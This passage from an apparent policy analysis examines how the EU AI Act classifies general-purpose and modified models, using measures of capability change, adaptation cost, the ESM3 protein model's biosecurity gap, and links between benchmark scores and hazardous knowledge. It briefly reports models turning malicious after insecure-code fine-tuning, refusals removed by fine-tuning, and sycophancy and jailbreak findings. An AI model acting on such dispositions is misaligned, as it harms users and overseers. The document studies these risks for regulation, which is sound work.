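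Useful skills can be just as close to the surface. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning brought a model with about 7 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers. They take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. Nobody could store much mathematics in that space, so nearly all the ability must already have been in the model. (The training itself took far more effort than the size of the update suggests, since the model had to attempt the problems many times.)

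A company that repeated the insecure-code experiment would not make GPT-4o more general, and probably not much more capable. It might change the model's systemic risk, which is the third kind of change the Commission recognises, but that change would not show up in the compute indicator. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider because the indicator isn't binding, but this part of the guidelines has no equivalent of the exceptions in paragraph 20.

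Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A company that fine-tuned a model on hate speech would become a provider however little compute it used. This works better than a compute threshold alone when the danger is obvious from the data. It would work less well for emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers who discovered it. Hacker and Holweg would also scan changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's archive. That may be sensible for managing risk, but it has little to do with the model's generality, which doesn't change.

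### Comparing behaviour before and after

A more direct approach is to test the model before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose this in another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies. They would reuse the ability scores from the framework by Burden and colleagues and add up the changes:

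distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

where a is the original model's score on an ability and b is the modified model's. Here is an example with invented scores for a model that a company has fine-tuned on code.

| Ability | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
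| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Distance | | | 1.3 |

The average score rises by less than 0.2 because the loss in language offsets part of the gain in reasoning, but the distance includes both changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change, 0.8, because the sum accumulates over successive modifications. If a second company raised the reasoning score by another 0.5, the distance from the original model would be 1.8. Splitting a large modification among several companies would therefore not hide it, as long as the regulator always compared the result with the original model.

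The sum also adds up measurement errors. If each score had a typical random error of 0.1, testing the same unmodified model twice would give an average distance of about 0.45, so a threshold would have to be well above that.

The second measure they describe, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

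Suppose two versions of a model each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means identical behaviour. The full version uses the probability the model gives to each option, not just its final choice.

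CAPA can detect a change that does not affect the ability scores, for example when a model gets different questions right but the same number at each level of difficulty. CAPA also depends more than the ability scores do on which questions the evaluator chooses. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform.

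That choice has a serious drawback. A model that turned malicious after training on insecure code could keep almost the same abilities, so the distance would be small. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and they suggest scoring tendencies too, but leave this to future work.

Their report is a proposal without experiments, and it sets no threshold for either measure. It does outline how researchers could find easily recorded indicators, by varying the strength of a common type of modification, measuring the distance each time, and checking what predicts it. The example is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and test each version. Quantisation needs no training data and hardly any compute, so the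 one-third rule could never detect its effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that removing skills is much easier than adding them, so the same amount of compute could indicate very different changes depending on the aim.

Another obstacle is the computing time the test needs. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 47 minutes on the kind of chip in the Commission's examples, running at half its maximum speed. The full ADeLe test takes a few GPU-hours even for a small model, and the company would need results for both the original and the fine-tuned version. Few small firms would accept a test that took several times as much computing time as the work it was checking, so some initial filter based on compute or data seems unavoidable.

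### Adaptation cost as a measure of generality

The amount of further training a model needs can also serve as a measure of the original model. This is the approach that Uuk and colleagues called adaptability. To turn it into a number, an evaluator could choose tasks that the developer didn't train for, set a standard for each, and record the fewest examples with which the model reaches it. Comparing this with an untrained model of the same design shows how much the earlier training helped:

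saving = examples needed from scratch / examples needed by the model

*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a very small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained small language models on arithmetic and varied how many of the practice problems contained a zero. A model first trained on ordinary web text correctly answered more than 60% of new problems containing a zero after 64 such examples, and more than 90% after 1,024. A model without the web-text training learned more slowly, and the researchers estimated how many examples it would need to match each result.

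The learning curves below use invented figures for a similar case.

| Examples | Pretrained model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 5% |
| 64 | 60% | 15% |
| 256 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 70% |
| 4,096 | 92% | 90% |

If the standard is 60%, the pretrained model needs 64 examples. The other model reaches 60% somewhere between 256 and 1,024 examples, or at 512 if its score rises evenly with each doubling of the number of examples. On that estimate, it needs eight times as many examples as the pretrained model. At a standard of 90%, it needs only four times as many. It never reaches 92%, so the ratio has no definite value at that standard.

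This last problem occurs in practice. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a pretrained model reached 69.5% on an unfamiliar shape-matching task after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while a model trained from scratch stayed at 0%. An evaluator could report only that pretraining greatly reduced the training needed. Robotics researchers avoid the issue by comparing pretrained models with one another. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) takes one robot model's best result with a given number of demonstrations and finds the fewest demonstrations, among the numbers tested, that another model needed to match it.

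Fine-tuning on more examples can also make a model worse. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore records the best result achieved with any number of examples up to 5,000, by which point performance on many of its tasks had stopped improving.

A saving measured on one task applies only to that task. To measure generality, the evaluator would count the held-out tasks on which a model meets the standard using a fixed number of examples, say 500. This brings back the problem of choosing a list of tasks, but it is fairer to some models. Davinci-002, which did badly on the ability scales, would probably have passed many of the tasks after a few hundred examples of each.

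The count suits the basic general-purpose label well because it records what downstream companies do with these models. It is much less useful for comparing the strongest models, which can do most office tasks from a written request. These models need no examples to adapt to such tasks, so the saving is again undefined.

### Adaptable within one field

Aurora, a model of the atmosphere and oceans developed at Microsoft, is a test case for whether a model that can be adapted with little extra training is therefore general. It has about 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on a large and varied collection of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, the tracks of tropical cyclones and high-resolution weather.

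Aurora resembles a general-purpose model in several ways. It has more than the one billion parameters given in recital 98, and one round of expensive training supports several products for different customers. For example, a hospital might use its pollution forecasts and a shipping company might use its wave forecasts. Aurora would probably also achieve large savings on most held-out tasks from Earth science.

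If the list of tasks also included translation, bookkeeping and programming, Aurora would achieve none of those outside its field. It takes in and produces grids of physical measurements, so it cannot receive a question in words. As a weather model, it falls outside the Commission's general-purpose category. That seems right, because although four kinds of forecast are distinct tasks by some definitions, they all depend on how air and water move, and "significant generality" should require more than that.

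The same pattern appears in narrower fields. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) found that a pretrained aerodynamics model did better than one trained from scratch with every amount of data tested. Pretraining helped, but the model is still too narrow to be called general.

A regulator could deal with this by choosing tasks from many fields and requiring savings in most of them. It would then have to define a field, which is easier than defining a task but still open to dispute. It would also need to price examples on a common scale, because one labelled complaint might cost a few cents while one aerodynamic example can require a long simulation. The variety of examples matters as well as their number. With small datasets, the aerodynamics model learned more from one example each of many shapes than from several examples each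 of fewer shapes.

### General models behind narrow interfaces

Companies often sell a general model as a narrow product. For example, AI Dungeon was a game built on GPT-3, though players could still use GPT-3's other abilities through their prompts. If the game had blocked those prompts, a test of it would have found almost no generality.

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a model can be general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The guidelines count a model inside a mobile app or a web chatbot as on the market. If a developer supplies a general model to a games company in the EU, the developer is the model's provider and the games company is responsible for the game as an AI system. A developer that builds its own general model into its own narrow product has both sets of duties.

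A developer that supplies a model outside the EU can exclude its use in the EU in clear terms. If the games company then sells its product there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small studio could therefore become responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

The legal classification therefore depends on the model behind the interface, which an evaluator can examine only with access to it. Measuring adaptation cost requires more access than asking the model questions, because the evaluator has to train it further. Companies that use a model only through an app cannot do that, so a regulator would have to get the parameters or access to a fine-tuning service from the provider.

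A provider could also make a model look harder to adapt by using a poor method, such as a badly chosen learning rate (how strongly each example changes the parameters). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that mixing in some of the original kind of training data makes the new examples more effective, so the same model seems easier to adapt. An estimate of how many examples a model needs is only the lowest number anyone has found so far. An outside researcher who teaches a model a task with 200 examples shows that 200 are enough, whereas a provider's failure with 2,000 may only reflect a poor method. The regulator should therefore accept low figures from anyone who can reproduce them and treat high figures from providers with suspicion.

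### Making a narrow model that stays narrow

Some providers may prefer to make the model itself narrow. A translation company could fine-tune a general model to refuse everything except translation. Users would find it narrow, and it would also appear narrow on a test made up only of questions.

This wouldn't remove the label for the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat all later development by the same provider, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model. An outside company that did the same with little compute would not become a provider, so the duties would stay with the original developer.

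Refusals are also easy to undo for anyone who can train the model. In one comparison, Betley and colleagues used models that researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and those models complied. A refusal to write poems is probably no harder to undo.

Developers can make deeper changes to a model through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills, and pruning, which deletes some of the parameters. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect both to reduce performance, possibly enough to limit the range of tasks the model can do, but they don't examine when it would stop being general-purpose. Evidence about bad behaviour gives some reason to doubt that such methods remove what they target. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that editing a model's parameters after harmful fine-tuning left the underlying disposition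 in place. Skills may differ from dispositions, but a developer who claims to have removed a skill should have to show that it is gone.

An evaluator can test whether a skill is gone or only hidden by trying to retrain it and comparing the effort with that of teaching the same skill to an untrained model. If the narrowed translation model wrote good summaries again after 50 examples, and an untrained model needed 50,000, the skill was only hidden. If both needed similar amounts, it was probably gone. As with any measure of adaptation effort, someone might later find an easier way to restore the skill.

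Training on narrow data from the start is probably the safest way to get a narrow model. Aurora has no hidden ability to write essays, because it never learned any language. But training this way is expensive and gives up the main advantage of starting from a general model. A provider can also keep a model narrow in practice by keeping the parameters secret and offering no fine-tuning, but only until the parameters leak or the provider changes its policy.

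### When adaptation gets cheaper

A fixed limit on the resources used to adapt a model would cover more models each year. Suppose a law classified a model as general-purpose if it could learn 30 of 50 held-out tasks with at most 500 examples each. Better pretraining would bring more new models within the limit, as intended. But better fine-tuning methods would also bring in old models that nobody had changed. A provider could correctly classify its model as narrow in January and find by June that a new technique had made it general-purpose.

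Using the saving instead of the number of examples would partly correct for this, because better methods may help untrained models too. But some methods help only models that already know a lot. For example, training 13 parameters would achieve almost nothing in a model that had learned no mathematics. A regulator could require a fixed method as well as a fixed limit. This would keep the results comparable, but they would increasingly understate what companies can do with a model as methods improve.

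The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers under the one-third rule as they use more compute, and Cursor's models suggest that this has begun. But developers are also training base models on more text, which raises the amount of compute a modifier can use without becoming a provider, while better methods reduce the amount needed for any particular change in behaviour. The rule will probably identify more of the companies that do heavy additional training, such as Cursor, but miss a growing share of the modifications that change a model's behaviour with very little compute.

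## ESM3, a protein model outside the general-purpose category

Leaving Aurora outside the general-purpose category does little harm, because a weather model is not very dangerous. ESM3 is a harder case. Like Aurora, it does many tasks in one scientific field and none outside it, but its field is proteins, and some researchers worry that such models could help people develop biological weapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce this danger. The AI Act imposes that duty only on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and ESM3 doesn't seem to qualify as general-purpose.

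### What ESM3 does

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, explain that the largest version learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. It learned by filling in hidden information about each protein, from a few amino acids to the whole shape.

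One model can therefore do several jobs for which biologists often use separate programs:

- predict a protein's shape from its sequence;
- find a sequence that should fold into a given shape;
- suggest what an unfamiliar protein does;
- design a new protein with features that the user specifies.

In the best-known demonstration, Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein. It is only 58% identical to the closest known one, and they estimate that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce that difference. The model also performs individual tasks well. In the supplement to the *Science* version, Hayes et al. (2025) report that the largest ESM3 scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy in predicting protein shapes, compared with 0.86 for ESMFold and 0.90 for AlphaFold 2, two specialised programs.

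Anyone can download ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an online service with safety filters.

### A compute figure for the wrong version

Qureshi and colleagues base their case on ESM3-open, because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it. They put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. But Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the version with 98 billion parameters. The usual formula shows that it cannot be right for the smallest one, even with all 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues cite:

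6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The true figure is lower still, because 771 billion is the number of unique tokens in the largest model's training data, and the smaller models were trained on less. The supplement lists the compute for each version.

| Version | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, short training | about 80 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 | No |
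| 1.4 billion parameters, long training (includes ESM3-open) | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | No |
| 7 billion parameters | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 98 billion parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |

The figure that Qureshi and colleagues use is therefore about 400 times too high for ESM3-open. This strengthens their conclusion that the model falls outside the Commission's guidelines, since it fails the compute condition as well as the language condition. But it weakens their proposal to drop the language condition, because only the largest ESM3 model would then meet the criterion. ESM3-open, which anyone can download and on which they base their risk assessment, would still be excluded.

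Compute is some indication of ability within the ESM3 family. Hayes et al. tested how often the models could design a protein around a specified binding site. After fine-tuning, the largest version solved about 66% of the tasks and a version with 1.4 billion parameters solved 19%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that larger versions should do better on harder tasks, but they describe the core functionality as the same across all three sizes.

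A small protein model is unlikely to reach 10^23 FLOP soon. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 12 trillion training tokens to do so. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that the main public databases contain about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If these had the same average length as the sequences in ESM3's training data, they would total roughly a trillion tokens, and the developer would have to train on all of them about 11 times.

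### Parameters, language and distinct tasks

All three sizes of ESM3 exceed recital 98's threshold of a billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision. Read literally, the recital makes even ESM3-open a general-purpose model. This is probably the best legal argument for including ESM3 in the category, but the same argument would also include Aurora and many other specialised models. A recital also cannot override the definition in Article 3(63), which requires that a model can perform a wide range of tasks.

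ESM3 fails the language condition, although it does use some human language. Users can prompt it with keywords that describe a protein's function, and its predictions can include keywords too. EvolutionaryScale took the original 68,103 keywords from written descriptions of proteins. This contradicts Qureshi and colleagues' statement that the model receives no human language at any stage. But ESM3 cannot form a sentence or answer a question, so a fixed list of keywords doesn't give it the range of abilities that the Commission associates with language.

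Whether ESM3 does a "wide range of distinct tasks" depends on how one divides up biology. Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks, including predicting structures and labelling functions. Biologists would probably consider these distinct, but all involve filling in missing information about a protein. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* classifies ESM3 as "general-purpose", which is reasonable in a database of biology models. The same survey found 58 models that other developers built on ESM3's predecessor, ESM-2, so models of this kind are easy to adapt within biology.

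The Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. If it were, there would be a good case for counting Aurora, which makes four kinds of forecast, and the category would include almost any scientific model with several uses. ESM3 would also fail the first step of the framework by Burden and colleagues, because it cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The Commission's criterion therefore seems to classify ESM3's generality correctly, even if the result is inconvenient for safety.

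### Why ESM3 escapes the safety duties

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a protein model that is not general-purpose cannot pose systemic risk in the legal sense, however much damage it could do.

The rules for high-risk systems don't fill the gap. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that those rules depend on a system's intended uses, and developers don't intend biological tools to be used for weapons. Article 2(6) might also exempt ESM3-open if EvolutionaryScale developed it solely for scientific research.

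Qureshi and colleagues think this outcome conflicts with the Act's purpose. Recital 110 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and they take this as evidence that lawmakers had biological risks in mind.

The recital supports them better than the annex does. A chatbot that could also read and write protein sequences would be general-purpose, and the reference in Annex XIII would be relevant to it. Halstead expects developers to combine language models with biological tools in this way and thinks the Act would cover the results. The reference is therefore useful even if every pure protein model stays outside the Act.

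### How much danger such tools add

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation rather than experiments. They also count obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these may be the hardest parts of an attack.

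Qureshi and colleagues report that Peppin and colleagues (2025) doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues also point out that few robust models of biological risk exist. The disagreement is partly about whether making some steps easier matters if others stay hard.

Suppose a group has a 50% chance of completing each of six steps and a 1% chance of completing the seventh. If the steps are independent, its overall chance is about 1 in 6,400. A tool that raises the chance to 60% on four of the easier steps doubles the overall chance, to about 1 in 3,100. The hard step still stops nearly every attempt, which supports Peppin and colleagues. But doubling a small chance could matter if many groups try or if the harm would be enormous.

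The risk assessment also doesn't mention the precautions in ESM3-open. EvolutionaryScale removed 10.6 million sequences from the model's training data, including proteins unique to viruses and proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed 14% of the keywords. Hayes et al. found that the model then predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins no better than a simple baseline, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. However, its predictions of viral proteins' shapes got only slightly worse. The outside experts who reviewed the release all agreed that its benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

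This evidence makes ESM3-open a weaker example of danger than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. The experts reviewed the model at the company's invitation, and Epoch AI warns that users who have a model's parameters can sometimes fine-tune it to restore a missing capability. A future developer could also release a stronger model without precautions, and the AI Act's safety duties still wouldn't apply.

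Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI in biology was advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Guerra was more concerned about open-source tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

Biological tools are also becoming easier to use. In 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use them successfully, because the tools required scientific knowledge and programming skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that language-model agents can already choose and operate several such tools, at least for initial tasks.

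The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which some experts emphasised that general models make biological knowledge available to more people, and others that specialised tools may raise the limit of what skilled people can do. The Act addresses the first concern more directly. The provider of a general model with systemic risk must assess what its agents could do with biological tools, but a skilled biologist can use those tools without an agent.

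### What surveys of biological tools found

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of these tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools, identified 367 that might have the most advanced capabilities, and chose 57 for a full assessment. They scored each on its misusable capabilities and on how mature and available it was.

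| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the tools with a red rating are open source. The 23% is a share of the 57 advanced tools, not of all biological tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, reports that the index doesn't disclose which tools were rated. The index therefore supports the claim that some specialised tools need attention, but it isn't evidence about ESM3 in particular.

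Epoch AI's survey covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them built for biology. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards. Among the most prominent language models in the survey, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Halstead considers most biological tools to be of limited risk, so these low figures are not necessarily alarming. A program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve in water, for example, has little need for a biosecurity review. But the figures show that developers of specialised models rarely check for risks voluntarily, so a regulator cannot assume that someone has already identified the dangerous models.

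Epoch AI also doubts that compute is the main limit on what biological models can do, and thinks the amount and quality of data matter more. If that is right, a compute threshold will be a weaker guide to danger for biological models than for chatbots.

### The case for separate rules

There are good reasons not to apply chatbot rules to protein models. For example, the AI Act's duties on copyright and training-data summaries would achieve little for a model trained mostly on public protein databases.

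A few large companies build the leading chatbots, but universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models in Epoch AI's survey. The 57 tools in the RAND index come from 24 countries. Heavy paperwork could discourage a university group from releasing a useful model, while a group outside the EU might ignore the rules.

ESM3 is also harder to test for safety than a chatbot. Testers usually check whether a chatbot reveals dangerous information that experts already have. Halstead warns that similar tests of a biological tool could produce new dangerous information, and that checking whether it was correct might require hazardous experiments. The Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk would need to be adapted carefully before it applied to ESM3.

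Halstead still recommends that governments regularly review the published research on these tools for signs of dangerous capabilities, and require companies that make DNA to screen every order. Screening works whichever model a customer used, and even if the customer used none. But Halstead expects that future tools could design agents that current screening would miss, so screening would have to improve along with the tools.

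### Comparing the remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose several ways to close the gap. The table shows how each would affect the smallest and largest versions of ESM3, with the 2023 US rule for comparison.

| Rule | ESM3-open | ESM3 with 98 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines without the language condition | Outside | General-purpose, but no safety duties |
| Guidelines that accept generality within one field, with the same compute threshold | Outside, unless the Commission makes an exception | General-purpose, but no safety duties |
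| Designation by the Commission under the current Act | Possible, but legally doubtful | Possible, but legally doubtful |
| Amended Act that separates systemic risk from generality | Possible | Possible |
| US compute threshold of 2023 | Outside | Covered, with a duty to report |

The Commission could remove the language condition from its guidelines without new legislation. ESM3's provider would then have to write documentation and a copyright policy, but it would have no duty to assess biological risks unless the Commission also designated the model as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and training the largest ESM3 took about a ninth of that. Removing the condition would also bring in large chess and weather models, which the Commission would have to exclude one by one.

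The Commission could avoid some of those mistakes by testing for generality only within biology, but a model's breadth is a poor guide to its danger. The test would exclude a tool that does only one dangerous thing and might include a broad model of harmless plant proteins. Halstead notes that some potentially risky tools do not perform a wide range of biological tasks.

Designation is the quickest remedy, and Qureshi and colleagues recommend combining it with new guidelines. The Commission could read "significant generality" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate the model under Article 51(1)(b). But it would have to contradict its own guidelines and argue that a model leading in one field has capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider could contest the decision. If the Commission won, developers of other broad scientific models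 might reasonably wonder whether their models were general-purpose too.

Amending Article 51 would address the problem most directly, because the Commission could then designate a dangerous model without treating it as general-purpose. However, an amendment would take time. Lawmakers would also have to rewrite the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which refers to general-purpose models. They would need new criteria too, since several of the measures in Annex XIII, such as the number of business users, are poor indicators of biological danger.

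Qureshi and colleagues also mention export controls and the proposed EU Biotech Act. The EU's export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses don't list biological AI models. Adding them could limit transfers to other countries, but not misuse inside the EU. Listing them would do little about a model people around the world have already downloaded.

### The American threshold for biological data

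In October 2023, a US executive order set a separate compute threshold for biological models. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own conditions, developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". They had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, safety tests and other risk management, but the order didn't require them to restrict access.

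The order was unclear about whether its reporting duty covered only general models. It imposed the duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition, reproduced in CNAS (2023), required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. A strict reading might have excluded most protein models. But the temporary thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them, and Epoch AI understood them to cover biological models directly.

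On that reading, the order dealt with ESM3 more sensibly than the EU's rules do. The largest version exceeded the threshold tenfold, and nobody had to decide whether predicting a protein's shape and designing a new one were distinct tasks. But ESM3-open was far below the threshold, as were most other biological tools, since Halstead found only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations in 2024. The threshold would therefore probably have missed most of the 13 tools later rated red in the RAND index.

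The threshold might have remained fairly suitable over time. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years, and that more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, so many would soon have crossed it at that rate. But its later survey still puts the top of the reported range at about 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the largest ESM3 model in 2024, so growth among the largest models seems to have slowed.

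The word "primarily" was easier to exploit. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included some protein data. Epoch AI thinks the lower threshold probably did not apply to it because most of its training data was text. A developer could go much further by training a model on ten trillion tokens that included all 7 billion known protein sequences, which would make up only about a tenth of the data.

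Adding text to a protein model's training data would have helped its developer avoid the American rule, but it could bring the model under the European one. A protein model that learned enough ordinary language to hold a conversation would meet the Commission's language condition, and at 10^24 FLOP it would probably count as general-purpose.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that instead expands voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models". The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover ESM3, because their threshold of 10^26 operations is almost a hundred times the compute used to train the largest ESM3 model.

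## Whether general scores predict dangerous capabilities in language models

The AI Act's safety duties rest on the idea that the most capable general-purpose models are also the most dangerous. ESM3 fits this idea badly, because any danger it poses comes from skill in a single field. Language models fit it better, because those that do well on ordinary benchmarks usually also know more about weapons and are better at breaking into computers. There are exceptions, some involving leading models.

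### General scores and hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks merely measure general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used the first principal component as a general score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, close to the 69% that Hobbhahn and colleagues later found with four benchmarks.

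They then compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models on two tests. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They made the same comparison with training compute for 21 of the models.

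| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scale so that a high score means a safer model, which makes their own figures negative.)

These are strong correlations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.875 means that the model with the higher general score in a random pair knows more hazardous biology about 85% of the time. WMDP behaves much like an ordinary benchmark. When one component accounts for 70.8% of the variation, a typical benchmark's correlation with it is about √0.708, or 0.84. The three hazard figures are all close to that. Compute predicts hazard scores about as well as the general score does, which gives some support to the EU's use of compute.

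However, the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of early 2024. Much of the correlation therefore comes from telling very weak models from strong ones, while a regulator usually has to tell apart models near a threshold. If general scores are less spread out but the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation falls to:

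r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Here r is the original correlation and k is the new spread divided by the old one. If r = 0.88 and k = 0.25, r′ is only about 0.42.

WMDP also tests what a model knows, not what it will agree to do. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlations were weak, between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want. A general score therefore predicts a model's hazardous knowledge much better than the strength of its refusals.

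### From knowledge to working attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes progress in several dangerous fields at once. Models came to outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. In cybersecurity, they went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40%, which is evidence of growing autonomy.

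General scores rose over the same period, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any two things that improve every year will correlate. Comparisons between individual models are more informative, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes several. AISI tested two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated computer networks to attack. One network, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

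| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

On average, the general score predicted the open models' lag in hacking well. They were four to seven months behind in hacking, and the trends report gives a general gap of four to eight months. But DeepSeek V4-Pro placed quite differently on the two hacking tests, and no single general score could predict both results. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't always tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to carry out a step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

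Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a clearer exception. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (July 2026), ranks the model's overall performance behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit.

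*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was wider on the hardest tasks, which involved flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 did not gain the ability to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models gained it in an average of 20.

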